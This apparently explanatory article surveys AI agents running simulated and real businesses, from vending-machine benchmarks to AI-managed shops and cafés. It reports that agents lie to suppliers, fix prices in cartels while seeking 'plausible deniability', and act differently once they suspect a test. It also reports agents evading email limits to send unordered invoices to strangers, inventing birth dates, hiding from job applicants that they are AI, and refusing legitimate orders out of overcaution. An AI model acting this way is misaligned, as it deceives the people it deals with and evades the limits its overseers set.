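The first agents often failed over such long runs. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on an earlier version of the simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went into a "meltdown", a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to when the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

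The best models now work as steadily in the last month as in the first. Andon Labs finds that they also get good prices, by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers. GPT-5.1 did neither very well. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it bought soda at $2.40 a can and once paid a supplier that had gone out of business.

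### The ranking and its trend

A model's score on the leaderboard is its average final balance over five runs, though Andon Labs ran the models it tested in September six times each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place in mid-November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The table's figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from that report, and its figures for some other models come from Andon Labs.

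| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (12th place) | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

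Small differences in score mean little with so few runs. Andon Labs reports a margin of plus or minus $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra's score, which is larger than Gemini's lead over Astra.

All of these models made money, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. Gemini's balance is 26% of that. The $63,000 is a calculation, and a person running the machine for a year might well miss some of the opportunities it assumes.

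The record has been rising by about $822 a month, according to a straight line that Andon Labs fitted before Gemini 4 came out. At that pace, agents would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But the record doubled between February 2026, when Opus 4.6 held it, and November. If it kept doubling at that rate, agents would reach $63,000 in about a year and a half. The data so far are consistent with both projections.

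Fable 5.2's twelfth place is surprising for a model that leads on operating a desktop computer. According to 新智元's account of Andon Labs' findings, the model recognized that it was in a test and recalled the paper describing the test, including that each product has a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales react to a change in price). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions.

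Fable 5.2 also ran the business too cautiously. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, paying about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. If a can sells for $2.50, paying $1.40 instead of $1.00 cuts the profit from $1.50 to $1.10. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score, and the model also had trouble remembering what it had done. So it might do better with a real machine, where it would have no test to suspect, but probably not as well as its scores on office work suggest.

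### A startup with staff and dishonest clients

An agent running a vending machine gets fast feedback. If it sets the price of water too high, sales drop the next day. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when mistakes take longer to show, using a simulated startup that does technical work for clients.

The agent starts with $200,000, has a fixed staff, and earns money by choosing jobs from a marketplace. Each job has a fee and a deadline, and missing the deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. Employees get a permanent raise for every completed job they worked on. An agent that puts the whole staff on every small job will meet its deadlines but slowly go broke, because payroll grows faster than income.

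In the simulation, completing jobs for a client builds trust, which can cut the work needed on that client's later jobs by up to half, but it also slightly reduces trust with every other client. The most successful agents settled on one or two clients early and were clearly ahead after about 60 days.

About a third of the jobs come from dishonest clients. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. These clients aren't labeled, so the agent has to notice which clients' jobs keep failing. It also has to record this in its notepad, because otherwise it sees only the last 20 turns of its history.

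He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 reliably finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, averaged $1.21 million at about one eleventh of the cost. Seven of the 12 models lost money on average.

Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Half the models accepted jobs from these clients more often than they would have at random, presumably because of the high fees. In two thirds of the runs, the agent's notes contained no list of clients to avoid, although a single line would have been enough. Using the notepad was the strongest predictor of success. Agents also lost money by assigning people with the wrong skills and taking on too many jobs at once.

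These results date from April 2026, and newer models would very likely do better. The top score on Vending-Bench 2 is now about twice that of Opus 4.6.

### Running a software company on incomplete data

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates an even more complicated company. The agent runs NovaMind, a subscription software business, for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. The score is the cash balance at the end, and the run stops if the balance goes negative.

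The simulator creates individual customers in 26 groups. Each customer subscribes if the product's quality is above the minimum they would accept at that price. The agent can't see those minimums or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and posts on simulated social media. Meanwhile, the economy changes and competitors raise customers' expectations.

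The effects are also hard to separate. The number of potential customers that a group supplies each day is roughly

reputation × room left in the market × time of year × social media reaction × surges in demand × (advertising + word of mouth).

Because these factors multiply, halving the company's reputation in a group halves what the same advertising brings in. An agent that saves money on customer support may see its advertising become less effective weeks later, and then make things worse by changing the advertisements.

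Most of the agents went bankrupt. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only models to finish above $1 million in their best runs, and none did so consistently across three attempts. A simple fixed-rule program with no AI model beat all of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because whoever wrote the rules presumably knew how the simulator worked, while the agents had to discover it. But it shows that a better strategy was available with the same tools.

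The agents' analysis was often good. The strongest agents wrote programs that forecast cancellations, billing dates and future cash under different scenarios. The agents had more trouble acting on their analysis for the full 500 days. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and won more customers than Fable 5, but once it had built up some cash it became passive and lost every customer. Opus 4.7 turned to cutting costs even earlier. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. Only cash counts towards the score, so an agent can score respectably and still leave behind a company with no customers.

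Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 at every level of reasoning effort, but on CEO-Bench, Fable 5 finished above its starting balance and Opus 4.7 didn't. A good score in one simulated business is therefore weak evidence that an agent can run a different one.

### Lying to suppliers

In Vending-Bench 2, many agents get lower prices by making false claims. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Honest mistakes about prices are common and don't count.

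Claude Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying another supplier $1.00 for a soda. It was actually paying $1.35, having asked for a discount to $1.00 and failed to get it. The supplier it lied to matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list.

Grok 4.7 made similar claims, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments that suppliers had sent by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

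An agent doesn't need to lie to do well, since GPT-6 Astra came second without ever lying. Lying may also work better in the simulation than it would in a real business. A language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and Chen and colleagues criticize this design because a simulated supplier can reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

### Fixing prices with rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Competition cuts their earnings. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 played four games against each other in September, their average balances were 27%, 25% and 12% lower, respectively, than when each ran a machine alone.

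The agents can avoid a price war by agreeing not to undercut each other, which is illegal between real competitors in most countries. In February, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had organized a cartel of this kind, raised the price of bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself on the result. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so.

Fable 5 colluded more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in Andon Labs' simulations. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still appear about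 one time in ten, so the results suggest a difference but don't establish it.

The model's reasoning is more troubling than the count. Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilization, with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests one possible explanation, that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, but warns against reading too much into a single test. Despite the collusion, Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals.

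Opus 5 went further and proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. The Japanese site TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that it also broke 11 agreements, versus two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. Five days before these results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a standard safety audit may not include a year of pressure to make money.

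Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but still lied to suppliers. So developers may be able to train one kind of misconduct out of a model without removing the others.

It isn't clear how much of this would happen in a real business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation doesn't prove how the model would behave in a live system. The instructions also tell the agent that only its bank balance matters, and it might behave better if an owner told it to obey competition law. Fable 5 argued that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, but according to TechFeed, Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can always tell a simulation from reality. A model that suspects a test whenever a supplier goes bankrupt could do the same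 in a real shop and decide that a real customer's refund doesn't matter.

### What a simulated market leaves out

The customers in these simulations follow formulas. Even in CEO-Bench, where customers' preferences change over time, the changes follow rules written in advance. An agent that works out the rules, or has read about them as Fable 5.2 had, can do well without understanding people. Real customers also react to things that no simulator includes. They might stop using a vending machine because it kept a neighbour's dollar or a café opened across the street.

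The agents also never have to find a product that people want. In Vending-Bench 2, people already buy soda and chips, and the agent only has to choose among familiar brands. In CEO-Bench, the product is a number for quality, which the agent raises by spending money. Gemini 4 Carbon turned $500 into 33 times as much, well above the tenfold gain Suleyman's test requires, but Andon Labs had chosen the machine, the location and the type of product. An AI taking Suleyman's test would have to come up with the product itself, and most of the risk in a new business is that nobody will buy the product.

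The simulated companies have no legal problems either. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 runs a fictional company called Vendings and Stuff, and begins with a bank account, an email address, a storeroom and a place for its machine. In reality, a person or a registered company has to sign the lease, hold the account, pay the taxes and take responsibility if a customer gets sick. An agent can fill in many of the forms, but somebody else has to be responsible for their contents.

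The Arena is the only one of these simulations in which competitors can think of new strategies, and even there an agent meets the same two or three rivals for a few games. In a real market, a rival could study an agent for months. If it noticed that the agent always matched the lowest price nearby, it could advertise water below cost on a single shelf, and the agent would lose its profit on every bottle it sold. Anthropic and Andon Labs later put an agent in charge of a real shop, where the people it dealt with could look for weaknesses like this.

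## Running a business with real money

Real customers can haggle, cheat, complain or stay away, and an agent that serves them badly can't start over. By the end of 2025, agents could run a small shop inside a friendly office at a profit while people stocked the shelves. Starting a business from nothing has proved much harder. In two trials in 2026, agents launched 22 businesses with real money, and none made a profit.

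### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes, and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as its wholesaler, but the agent wasn't told this.

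The agent was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also took up a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders for unusual items, and it refused requests for harmful items.

The agent was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Its largest loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others joined in, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

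The agent also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If an item costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, a 25% discount turns a profit of 60 cents into a loss of 15 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The strangest failure began on 31 March, when the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which security had explained it all as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

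The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent. But the company thought better tools, clearer instructions and newer models could fix most of the failures.

### Newer models, checklists and an AI chief executive

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), tested that prediction. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

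| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) | Better sourcing and pricing, though the other changes also contributed |
| A record of what each item had cost | Less risk of selling below cost |
| A web browser and better search | Easier comparison of suppliers, prices and delivery times |
| Payment links | The agent could collect the money before ordering |
| A required check before quoting a price or delivery date | Higher prices and longer waits, but realistic ones |
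| An AI chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
| A separate agent for branded merchandise | Decent profits on many items, and a shopkeeper free to concentrate on food and drink |

Anthropic counts the required check among the most effective changes, but thinks the chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, may have held the business back. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Cash and the shopkeeper also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

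The boss agent and the agent it managed ran on the same model, which probably explains why the checklist worked better than the boss. A checklist makes the agent look up facts, such as the supplier's price, while a second copy of the model adds another opinion with the same tendency to please customers.

Anthropic made these changes gradually and without a control group, so nobody can say how much each one contributed to the improvement. The customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts.

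Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried the same arrangement of shopkeeper and chief executive in their newsroom, starting with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

Andon Labs had similar trouble in other offices. By August 2025 it had seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, but its *Safety Report August 2025* found that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff intervened regularly.

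By the end of that year, the best models were running the machine at Anthropic profitably, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think people could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, since his company now offers a platform for AI-run businesses. The claim is plausible for this shop, but the shop is an easy case because its customers work a few steps away and tell the agent what they want to buy, while most new businesses have no customers.

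### Two trials that began without customers

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests whether AI agents can come up with a business, which the company's vending machine simulation leaves out. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business.

The businesses in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) opened on 30 November. Each had a US bank account, a debit card, an account with the payment company Stripe, web hosting, email and a browser, and the agent running it could start other agents to help. The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages to strangers. Agents had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

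All 15 businesses lost money. In the table, the sales and loss figures come from Andon Labs, and the revenue figures come from Faisal. Spending is revenue plus loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |

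Together, the agents lost $2,742 of their $15,000. The smallest loss was $18, at Astra's Exhibit Volume, and the largest was $503, at Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs. Andon Labs left out the cost of running the models.

In August 2026, Bottleneck Labs ran a similar trial with much looser rules, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each got $300, an unrestricted computer, an email address, and bank and Stripe accounts. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." After 72 hours, they had spent about $360 and had no revenue except $5 that one agent had paid itself.

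### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit. All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten them with a profit of zero. Almost any serious attempt to build a business lowers the score over three days, because advertising costs money from the first day while repeat customers and recommendations take longer to arrive.

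Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That may have been correct, and an owner would want a manager to stop buying ads that lose money. But the ranking doesn't distinguish an agent that tests an idea and drops it from one that hardly tries.

The Bottleneck Labs trial shows that a small loss can be weak evidence of business skill. Its agents lost an average of about $51 each, which would have beaten all three of Andon Labs' models on this measure. But most of them spent the majority of the 72 hours asleep (waiting, with no work in progress), and one waited for more than 40 hours without a break.

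A run of several months would make the ranking more informative, because an active agent would have time to earn back what it spent finding its first customers, while an idle one would still have zero at the end.

### Choosing an offer and opening for business

Within three days, Fable found things that strangers would pay for, and it made at least one sale in four of its five businesses. Its most promising offer was probably Rescheck Desk, which sold builders the energy reports they need for permits. Four sales brought in $316, but the business lost $134. Two more sales at the average price of $79 would have covered that loss, ignoring any extra delivery costs. Same Day Funeral Programs brought in slightly more, $338 from two sales, but spent over $800 to get them.

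Buyers of a permit report or a funeral programme have a deadline and can't easily do without the document. Fable's other five sales, four of them at a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up, brought in only about $44 in total. What each business sold therefore mattered a great deal, even though the same model ran all five.

Bottleneck Labs' agents made worse choices about what to sell. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public software projects, xAI's Grok 4.5 rewrote CVs, and GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages that weren't attracting buyers. These are natural choices for a language model, but many potential customers already have a chatbot that can do the same work. Andon Labs' rule against such offers helped its agents avoid this problem.

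Neither trial tested whether an agent could open a business bank account, because the organizers supplied the accounts. The agents did have to sign up for other services, and the models behaved very differently when they did, as the discussion of legal limits below shows.

Building the site was the easiest stage. Each of Andon Labs' 15 businesses has a homepage at its own web address. Qwen's audit service, CodeProbe, worked well enough that one software developer publicly recommended it, although the agent had offered him a free audit in exchange.

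### Finding customers

All 12 sales in Andon Labs' trial came from Google advertisements. Bottleneck Labs' agents barely advertised. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and their sites had 11 genuine visitors. Even if 4% of visitors normally buy something, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 64% of the time (0.96¹¹). So the lack of revenue is very weak evidence that nobody would have wanted their products.

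They sent 2,797 emails instead. Grok collected the addresses of job seekers from public threads on the technology forum Hacker News and offered them its CV service. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. GPT-5.6 Sol sent only 20 messages and got no replies.

When Qwen reached its email limit, it paid for a second email service and sent another 113 messages before that provider blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice. It sent 50 strangers invoices of $49 to $599, totaling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was legitimate because the recipients had already received a free audit. Grok used the same trick to send $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice.

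Qwen's persistence would have been useful if a payment page had broken, but here it treated a limit that protects strangers as a technical fault. Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages prevents this kind of harm and pushes agents towards advertising, which at least reaches people who are searching for something. But the two trials used different models as well as different rules, so the better behaviour in the second can't be attributed to the rules alone.

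Advertising brought Fable visitors, but few of them bought anything. Faisal reports that 1.7% of its clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply roughly 650 clicks. If 4% of those visitors had bought something at the same average price, there would have been about 26 sales, and revenue would have been

$698 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,640.

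Fable spent $1,711, so its total loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70. This excludes the cost of delivering the 15 extra orders, which at, say, $5 each would bring the loss to about $145. Without those costs, Fable would have needed a rate of about 4.2% to break even.

So most of Fable's loss came from visitors who left without buying, and a better page or a more relevant advertisement might have persuaded some of them to buy. But 4% is a demanding comparison, because businesses that reach it have often had months to improve their pages and collect reviews, while Fable had three days. Eleven sales is also a small sample, so Fable's true rate could be anywhere between about 0.9% and 3%.

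Computing costs would make the losses larger. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running its seven models, or $400 each, more than the $300 each agent had to invest. At $400 per business, computing for Fable's five businesses would have added $2,000 to its loss. This is only a rough estimate because the models and their prices differ, but it suggests that a business this small could match the human conversion rate and still lose money.

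### Delivery, refunds and the books

Digital products are easy for an agent to deliver because it can make them itself, but two of Andon Labs' three models still had trouble with delivery. Neon promised customers things it didn't yet have. Astra interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Astra made no sales, partly because it refused these orders.

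Agents that sell physical goods still depend on people. In Project Vend, staff delivered the products and stacked the shelves in both phases. In the second phase, the agent also couldn't pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each purchase.

The evidence on refunds is thin. Andon Labs' new businesses made 12 sales in three days, too few to produce many complaints. In the office shops, people paid out refunds by hand. Once, when they were slow to respond, an agent acting as chief executive filled its notes with text in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created a series of useless tasks. Some agents have been too generous with refunds and others too stingy. Seymour Cash tripled refunds in a real shop, while Grok 4.7 refused most of them in a simulated one.

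Agents are already useful for routine bookkeeping. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes one used by the founder and only employee of Kubrio, a platform where children make films and games. Each morning the agent checks account balances, new and cancelled subscriptions, failed payments and refunds, and sends him a report. He plans to let it pay contractors as well, but will approve every payment himself.

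Agents have had more trouble judging what the figures mean. In one of Andon Labs' office shops, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent welcomed this as an investment. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. The agent correctly subtracted the payments to get a balance of $48,987, but didn't notice that it had given the money away. It had also agreed to sell someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

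The agent recognized the danger only after someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable. It then calculated that it had promised goods worth about $493,000 for $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Since it could do the calculation when prompted, a required check before each unusual sale would probably have prevented the problem.

### Who signs and who pays

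Some of the agents' legal mistakes should become rarer as models improve. In the second phase of Project Vend, the agents were ready to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. A model with better legal knowledge, or one that looks up the law first, can avoid both mistakes.

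Identity checks are a different kind of obstacle, because even a more capable agent has no true date of birth to give. When sign-up forms asked for one, Neon twice made up a date, but Fable refused, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon needed less human help as a result, but an account opened with a false date of birth could be closed at any time.

Even services designed for agents keep a person in this role. Bank of Bots announced what it calls the first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with a cryptographic key and received the money, but the agent's human operator completed the identity check, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs gave an agent a real shop to run, people helped with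 the lease and permits, and Andon Labs became the staff's legal employer.

Terms of service raise a related problem, since accepting them creates a contract. Astra refused to accept websites' terms on behalf of its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times in 77 hours. This made it bad at running a business on its own, but its caution had some basis, because someone has to be bound by the contract and an agent can't be sure that the owner would agree. The owner could solve most of this by giving written permission in advance to accept ordinary terms up to a certain cost.

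Other companies can also refuse to deal with agents. The advertising group Dentsu gave two shopping agents a credit card in November 2026, and they placed 22 orders worth $1,846. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that the bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu's staff had to clear them by hand. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, and another let through only three of nearly 150. These barriers could fall quickly if shops decide that agents are worth having as customers, and Walmart has already built a separate access point for them.

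Liability will probably be slower to change. D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, describes a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could pay full price and claim the discount later. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and made the airline pay.

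D'Souza, who founded an AI company, concludes that the economy needs AI systems that can take responsibility themselves. But responsibility is useful to a customer only if someone can pay. The tribunal's decision worked because Air Canada had money and a reputation to protect. An agent with $1,000 in the bank could have covered only about 2% of the $49,000 given away during the happy hour. An owner who could blame the agent would also have less reason to watch it.

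A business can still count as unassisted if a person lends it a name at the start and then leaves it alone. If the person approves every payment, as Kubrio's founder plans to, the work is supervised. Even an owner who plans to leave the business alone may have to step in. Qwen sent invoices to fifty strangers through a payment account that Bottleneck Labs had set up, and Bottleneck Labs had to notice the complaints, stop the agent and cancel the charges.

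## Managing people and other agents

In two trials that began in April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of human staff. The agents recruited people and kept a shop and a café open for months, but they rarely noticed poor work and did little about the poor work they noticed. Both businesses were losing money in their latest published accounts. Agents have done better at managing other agents, at least on jobs that can be split into independent parts.

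### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock (mostly books, candles, games and gifts), set the prices and hired two full-time workers. By August, it was directing three people through Slack. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, according to Observer, and on Claude Fable 5.2 by December, according to a photo in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*.

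Andon Café opened in Stockholm two weeks after the shop. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona handles nearly everything else.

### Hiring and scheduling

Much of recruitment is web work, which suits an agent well. Luna advertised on Indeed and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes over Google Meet with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It sensibly turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants it was an AI, and explained to an Andon Labs employee that telling them "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

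Both agents were less sensible about pay. Mona offered one barista candidate more than they had asked for and agreed to raises for others before they had started work, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). Luna offered women $2 an hour less than the man it hired, according to the magazine Success. There are too few employees to tell whether the difference reflects bias or experience, but an employer might have to justify it.

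Luna also judged applicants too kindly. When it needed to replace a worker in the summer, it favoured someone with a muddled CV who had missed the first interview. Andon Labs ran 21 simulations of the decision, and Huxiu reports that two thirds of the models took the muddled CV as a sign of long experience, so changing the model might not fix the problem.

Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on the first day, according to SFist (2026). bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that the agent also had too few people for the weekend rush until Andon Labs' staff discussed the problem with it.

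Luna and Mona together received 26 requests for leave and approved all of them. One of Luna's employees asked at short notice to attend a friend's graduation. Nobody could cover the shift, and the employee offered to come in after all, but Luna insisted that the employee take the day off, and the shop stayed closed. Another employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, although Huxiu notes that local law restricts working seven days in a row. Andon Labs had to get Luna to withdraw the approval.

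Managers also need to remember the leave they approve. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that a barista told the news agency AFP that Mona didn't remember his holiday requests.

### Instructions and priorities

The agents gave many instructions, but often at the wrong time or about the wrong thing. Both sent messages at night. Mona regularly asked the barista to pay for purchases out of his own pocket. In photos of the shop floor, Luna kept mistaking an electrical outlet cover for a loose coaster and asking Felix Carson, an employee, to pick it up. Carson ignored some requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended, according to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

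Mona set up the café's electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at daily ordering. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

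Andon Labs blames the repeat orders on Mona's limited context window. The eggs were a different kind of mistake, because Mona didn't know the kitchen had no stove, which anyone standing there would have known. A better memory helps with this only if someone has told the agent about the stove.

### Following up and correcting poor work

One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy in its employee handbook but lost track of it. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna recorded 27 late arrivals across the whole staff and usually replied with some version of "no worries". In July an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna logged as "no issue".

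Reports differ on whether Luna warned the employee who was often late. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, but Huxiu reports that Luna never issued a formal warning. Both may be right if the warnings were informal chat messages.

Eventually, an Andon Labs employee asked Luna to search its memory for its own policies. Luna first recommended a formal warning, but after the employee asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit", it recommended dismissal. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs conceded to Time that the question was leading. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* reports that Luna still offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an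 alternative. Andon Labs' staff reviewed the recommendation and held the final conversation with the worker.

People supplied the reminder, the doubt and the final decision, although headlines called this the first time an AI had fired a person. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Andon Labs also replayed the case with seven models and found that most would have made the same choice. This suggests that models can assess a case of misconduct once someone lays it out for them. Luna had failed earlier, when it had to notice a pattern across weeks of separate messages without being asked.

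Luna sometimes acted on its own. When it saw on a security camera that an employee was using a phone during a quiet hour, it rewrote the handbook to tighten the rules, though the phone use was harmless. It then forgot the rules while the shop stayed shut. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel, which a human manager would have known not to do.

### How much of the loss is rent

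The published figures for Andon Market conflict. Entrepreneur, citing The New York Times, reports that the shop was "down $62,000" after about four months. Mint, citing Time, reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a loss of about $39,000.

| Account | Loss | Rent over the period | Rent as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur, four months | $62,000 | $30,000 | 48% |
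| Mint, five months | $38,814 | $37,500 | 97% |

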